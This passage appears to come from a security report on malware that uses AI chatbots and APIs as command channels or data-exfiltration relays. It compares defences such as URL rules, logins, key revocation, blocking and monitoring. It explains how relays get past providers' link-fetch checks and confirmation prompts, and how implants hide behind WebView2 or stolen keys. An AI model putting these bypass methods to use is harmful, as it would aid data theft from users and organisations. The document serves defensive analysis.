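| NIK C2 | Analysis of stolen data; orders use an ordinary server | Yes, when the operator sends a prompt | OpenAI API key, possibly the victim's | OpenAI or the key's owner for the AI queries; the server's host for C2 | Active server found; no confirmed victim |
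| Akamai | None; the attacker's server imitates one | None shown | None for an AI service | Tencent Cloud, for the server that imitates an AI interface | Samples found; no victim described |

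## Which defences work against which case

Beckerich and colleagues proposed three defences but tested none of them: restricting the websites that plugins may open, blocking AI services on the network, and scanning programs for embedded prompts. AI companies would have to restrict the websites, while an organisation can block AI services on its own network and security companies can build the scanners. Defending against the later cases also takes controls they didn't propose, such as requiring a login and monitoring which programs contact an AI service.

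### Restricting what the model may open

RatGPT proposes that plugins open only sites that meet certain conditions, such as a minimum domain age, a valid HTTPS certificate and a domain name instead of a bare IP address. The last condition would have stopped the researchers' own program, which reached its server by IP address, but not an attacker who had registered a domain. Grok and Copilot already refused bare IP addresses and unencrypted pages when Check Point Research tested them, and a newly registered domain with an HTTPS site met both requirements. A certificate shows that whoever runs the site controls the domain name and can encrypt the connection, which is also true of an attacker with a registered domain.

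A minimum domain age might have delayed the Check Point test, but the SesameOp attackers stayed in their victim's network for months, and a group that patient could wait for a domain to age. It would also stop ChatGPT users from opening the site of a new business or last week's conference. Beckerich and colleagues don't suggest how many days the minimum should be.

OpenAI now checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link that starts on a trusted domain can end on an attacker's server. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. ChatGPT therefore opens a page automatically only if that exact address appears in an index of the public web, which OpenAI's crawler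 builds without access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user.

An address that carries stolen data is almost certainly missing from the index, because it contains text from one particular machine. The check should therefore stop an implant from sending out its results. However, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, ChatGPT also accepts an address that the user has entered directly, and treats it as safe for the rest of that chat. The blogger describes this as their own understanding of how the product works.

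Anthropic has a similar rule for the tool it offers to developers. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or earlier search results. It can't construct new ones, although Anthropic warns that some risk of data theft remains.

These rules work well against indirect prompt injection. Suppose a web page tells the model to add the user's email address to a link and open it. The resulting URL is new and the user never supplied it, so the service refuses or asks first. In a relay, however, the implant writes the user's message and can include the complete URL, with the stolen data already in it.

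Asking for confirmation has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check for information that the assistant learned in the conversation and is about to send to a third party. ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. Asking gives a deceived user a chance to object, but in a relay the malware controls the session in which the question appears.

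OpenAI could remove the exception for addresses in user messages. That would make it much harder to send data out through ChatGPT, but it would also show a warning to people who paste a link to an unlisted page for ChatGPT to read. OpenAI already asks users for confirmation on every link to a site that has opted out of its cataloguing.

Anthropic's tool has other limits that would slow a relay down. It rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, so a text file of 10,000 characters would take more than 40 requests. It also caches pages, so an implant polling the same address might receive an old command. Anthropic does this for speed, though, and doesn't guarantee how long a cached copy lasts. Developers can restrict the tool to chosen domains and cap the number of fetches, but an attacker using their own key can leave both settings off.

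ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode would block the relay in any session that used it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and the attacker's server would receive nothing. Search results may be old or missing in this mode, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. Users also lose agent mode, deep research and file downloads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people.

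Only logged-in users can turn on Lockdown Mode, and it protects only the sessions in which they use it. RatGPT carried tokens for the attacker's account, and the Check Point program used no account. An employee who turned on Lockdown Mode would have protected their own conversations from prompt injection but would not have affected either implant.

None of these restrictions would have affected SesameOp, which never asked OpenAI to open a web page.

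### Logins, rate limits and revoked keys

Providers can also control who uses the service and how much they use it. SesameOp depended on an OpenAI account, so OpenAI cut off its command channel by disabling the API key and the account. Closing an attacker's account doesn't affect legitimate users.

Check Point Research points out that when malware uses an assistant's public website without logging in, the provider has no key to revoke and may have no account to block. The provider can still refuse to open the attacker's domain, but the attacker can register another. The provider can also limit traffic from the victim's internet address, but everyone in an office may share that address, so the limit could affect other people too.

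Check Point Research recommends that providers require authentication for web fetch. A provider could still let visitors chat anonymously and require a login only when they want the assistant to open a page. This would have stopped the Check Point program as built, but it would add a step for casual users and reduce privacy somewhat.

A determined attacker can still get an account, but the provider can close it, and it may leave a trail. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, a post by the security company Intezer, notes that investigators can trace a payment method. It describes attackers avoiding this by stealing access or using free services, including some that require no key.

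Stolen keys also make revocation slower. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports 284 different Hugging Face keys across samples of LAMEHUG, so the malware could keep working after Hugging Face had cancelled one. The keys had appeared in a collection of leaked credentials in 2023, about two years before the malware came to light. A provider that searched such collections could have cancelled the keys before the attack. The rightful owners would have had to replace them, but they needed to do that anyway.

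Rate limits are less effective against a patient attacker. The message cap and CAPTCHAs made RatGPT awkward to run, but the staged theft needed only about ten messages. A limit low enough to prevent that would make a chatbot useless to ordinary customers. Limits work better against the theft of large files.

### Blocking AI services on the network

An organisation can block AI services with firewall rules or by preventing its machines from looking up the services' domain names. Beckerich and colleagues call this "extreme", but it would have stopped RatGPT, the Check Point program and SesameOp's command channel on any machine the block covered.

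The drawbacks of blocking AI tools depend on how much staff rely on them. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work and 44% admitted using them in ways that broke their employer's rules. They argue that blocking these tools without first knowing who uses them pushes people towards personal devices, where the employer can't monitor their use.

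A company can make blocking less disruptive by approving one assistant and blocking the rest, but approving Copilot leaves open one of the two services that Check Point used. A complete block also takes constant maintenance. Canale and Soulis compiled a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services, including companies that resell access to other companies' models, and they report that such lists change monthly. Laptops outside the office may also bypass the company's firewall.

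Blocking AI services makes most sense on machines that have no reason to use them. A payroll server rarely needs a chatbot, so a block there would disrupt almost nothing. But it would not stop NIK C2 or the malware that Akamai found, since neither receives its commands through an AI company.

### Searching programs for prompts and keys

The scanner that RatGPT proposes would also have to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and recognise new variants. SentinelLABS built something similar in 2025, assuming that malware which uses a commercial model must contain a way to access the model and a prompt to send it.

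SentinelLABS first searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for the recognisable patterns in AI companies' API keys. The search found more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys, but almost all the samples were harmless. Developers leave keys in their programs by mistake, or because they don't know better. The researchers then prioritised files with unusually many keys, since earlier malware had carried spare keys, and this worked but took a lot of time.

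SentinelLABS also searched for text structured like a prompt and had a language model score how malicious each prompt looked, so that a person could review the highest-scoring ones first. It calls this method especially successful but gives no error rate. The project as a whole uncovered MalTerminal, a program that asks GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for remote control. MalTerminal used an OpenAI interface that the company retired in November 2023, so it may be the oldest known malware of its kind. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

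This method would have had a good chance of detecting RatGPT, which contained a jailbreak, requests for malicious functions and a ChatGPT token, all thinly disguised. A pure relay contains much less to detect. The Check Point program had no key, and its prompt asked an assistant to summarise a web page about cats. A scanner could detect the prompt, but a model classifying its intent would be unlikely to rate it as malicious.

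Scanning for prompts and keys works best against malware that relies on a model to write its code or choose its actions. SesameOp had a key but sent no prompts. Microsoft found that a separate loader unscrambled the main program before running it, so a search of the stored file could have missed the key. NIK C2 doesn't need to contain a prompt or a key, because its operator can write the prompt later and the implant can use a key already on the victim's machine.

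### Watching programs on the machine

Security software on the victim's machine can record which program opened each connection, which is hard to tell from outside the machine. Microsoft's SesameOp analysis includes a query that groups the recorded connections to OpenAI's developer interface by program. For each program, it shows the total number of connections, how many days they occurred on and how many machines made them.

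A query can list the programs that contact OpenAI and the number of machines each does so from. A system utility that contacts OpenAI every day from one machine deserves more scrutiny than a popular code editor that does so from 300. SesameOp ran inside another program's process, so the list would have shown that program's name. Although the name might look legitimate, an analyst could still ask why the program needed OpenAI. Analysts have to judge for themselves what is malicious, but the query takes little effort to run if the organisation already collects the data, and it doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

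The query would have missed RatGPT, which used the ChatGPT website, and the Check Point program, which used Grok and Copilot. An organisation can add those websites to the query, but then most of the results will be browsers. The Check Point program is especially hard to single out because it opened the assistants in WebView2, a browser component that comes with Windows 11 and is used by many legitimate applications. The connection comes from WebView2's own process, so a list of programs would show WebView2 instead of the implant. The analyst has to find out which program started WebView2, and the query doesn't collect that information.

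In November 2026, Canale and Soulis studied a closely related problem, how to detect AI agents that employees run on Windows machines without permission. Like some implants, these agents contact a model and then run commands. They are hard to detect because ordinary software behaves the same way. For example, a developer's tool may download a package from the internet and run commands to install it.

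To test detection, the researchers built 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins" of agents, which ran the same script but contacted a non-AI service. Two simple rules looked for a program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. One caught nine agents and the other caught ten, but both also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. The researchers' own tool, Agent Detector, also checked whether the remote service was a known AI provider. With standard user rights, it caught all 12 agents in most of five runs and flagged none of the harmless programs.

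These results come from one workstation and overstate how well Agent Detector works, as the researchers acknowledge. They had corrected the tool after seeing some of the same test cases, and they scanned each agent seconds after it started, whereas the tool normally scans once an hour. When they scanned at random moments while an intermittently connecting agent was working, the tool found it in 15 of 40 scans. It also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds and another that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

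Agent Detector might have flagged RatGPT's Python program, because the program contacted ChatGPT and ran shell commands. But Agent Detector deliberately excludes browser connections, which the researchers leave to the company's web proxy, so it could miss a relay inside a browser component. It also can't detect when an attacker has taken control of approved software, as in Darktrace's demonstration with Claude Code.

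Canale and Soulis suggest supplementing their hourly scans with continuous monitoring, using a rule that flags any program that looks up an AI service and then starts a shell. This could catch implants that run between scans, but they did not test it. It would also collect far more data about employees. Even the hourly scans can build up a record of when each person works with an agent, and they note that European employers have to inform staff about such monitoring.

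### Watching the network

An IDS has less information, because it usually sees an encrypted connection to a reputable company. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) tested two common kinds of network monitoring on a related type of traffic, the calls AI agents make to remote tools, often through a standard format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These calls are automated and can arrive in rapid bursts, so they might resemble an implant polling its server.

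Sohail simulated 11 patterns of traffic, including a person browsing, two kinds of C2 and several kinds of MCP use. Each pattern ran five times for 60 seconds, in encrypted, decrypted and unencrypted form. Suricata, a widely used IDS, checked the traffic against 44,236 active rules and produced no actionable alerts on the MCP traffic. A few unencrypted runs triggered a minor warning, but only because Sohail's traffic generator left out a header. Decrypting the traffic made no difference, because none of the rules described malicious use of MCP.

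The other tool, RITA, scores how regularly one machine contacts another, from 0 to 1. Sohail treated 0.8 as the level that calls for action. Every pattern scored 0.0, including the simulated C2. RITA needs a minimum number of connections to calculate a score, and the C2 runs logged fewer than 12, so their zeros don't show that RITA would miss real C2.

Sohail interprets RITA's zero scores for MCP as a real gap in detection, arguing that an agent's pauses are too irregular for RITA to flag. That explanation fits an agent that pauses between calls, but not the simulated MCP system that sent requests at a steady, rapid pace and still scored zero. Too few logged connections could also explain that result, so the Suricata finding is more reliable than the RITA one.

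Sohail did not test chat-based relays, and nobody has reported running RITA on RatGPT's traffic over several hours. Such a test might well produce a high score, because RatGPT polled at a fixed interval and RITA measures that kind of regularity.

Sohail proposes that agents label their traffic when they open a connection, so that a company can apply separate rules to it without decrypting everything. This would help a company manage legitimate agents, but an attacker whose malware uses a chatbot's ordinary website would have no reason to add the label.

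Even an accurate detector can overwhelm the analysts who check its alarms, because infected machines are rare. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines, one of them infected, and its detector always catches the infected machine but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. That produces about 100 false alarms for each real one, so each alarm has roughly a 1% chance of being real. If the detector reassesses every machine daily, the analysts could face about 100 false alarms every day.

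Combining clues can reduce false alarms. An analyst might investigate only machines where an unfamiliar program contacts an AI service at regular intervals. If each of these two clues wrongly flagged 1% of clean machines and the errors were unrelated, only about one clean machine in 10,000 would show both. In practice the errors overlap, since a developer's own script can be unfamiliar and also run at regular intervals. Grouping results by program, as Microsoft's query does, also saves work because a harmless tool on 80 machines produces one row instead of 80 separate alarms.

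### Matching controls to cases

The table applies these controls to the cases described earlier. Its entries are inferred from how each case worked, because nobody has tested most of these combinations.

| Case | Controls likely to stop or expose it | Controls likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| RatGPT | Refusing bare IP addresses; closing the ChatGPT account; scanning for its prompts | Monitoring only OpenAI's developer interface |
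| Grok and Copilot relays | Requiring a login for web fetch; blocking both assistants; tracing which program opened the browser component | Revoking keys; scanning for keys; refusing bare IP addresses |
| SesameOp | Revoking the key; listing programs that contact OpenAI's developer interface | Restricting websites; scanning for prompts |
| Darktrace's Claude Code channel | Revoking the stolen key | Looking for unapproved agents, if the company has approved Claude Code |
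| LAMEHUG | Blocking Hugging Face; scanning for prompts and keys | Revoking one key at a time |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Blocking all four model providers | Revoking keys at only one provider |
| x47.c | Ordinary defences against botnets | Blocking Grok, because local rules take over |
| NIK C2 | Blocking its own C2 server | Blocking OpenAI; scanning the implant for prompts and keys |
| Akamai's imitation of AI traffic | Checking whether the domain belongs to an AI company | Any control that an AI company operates |
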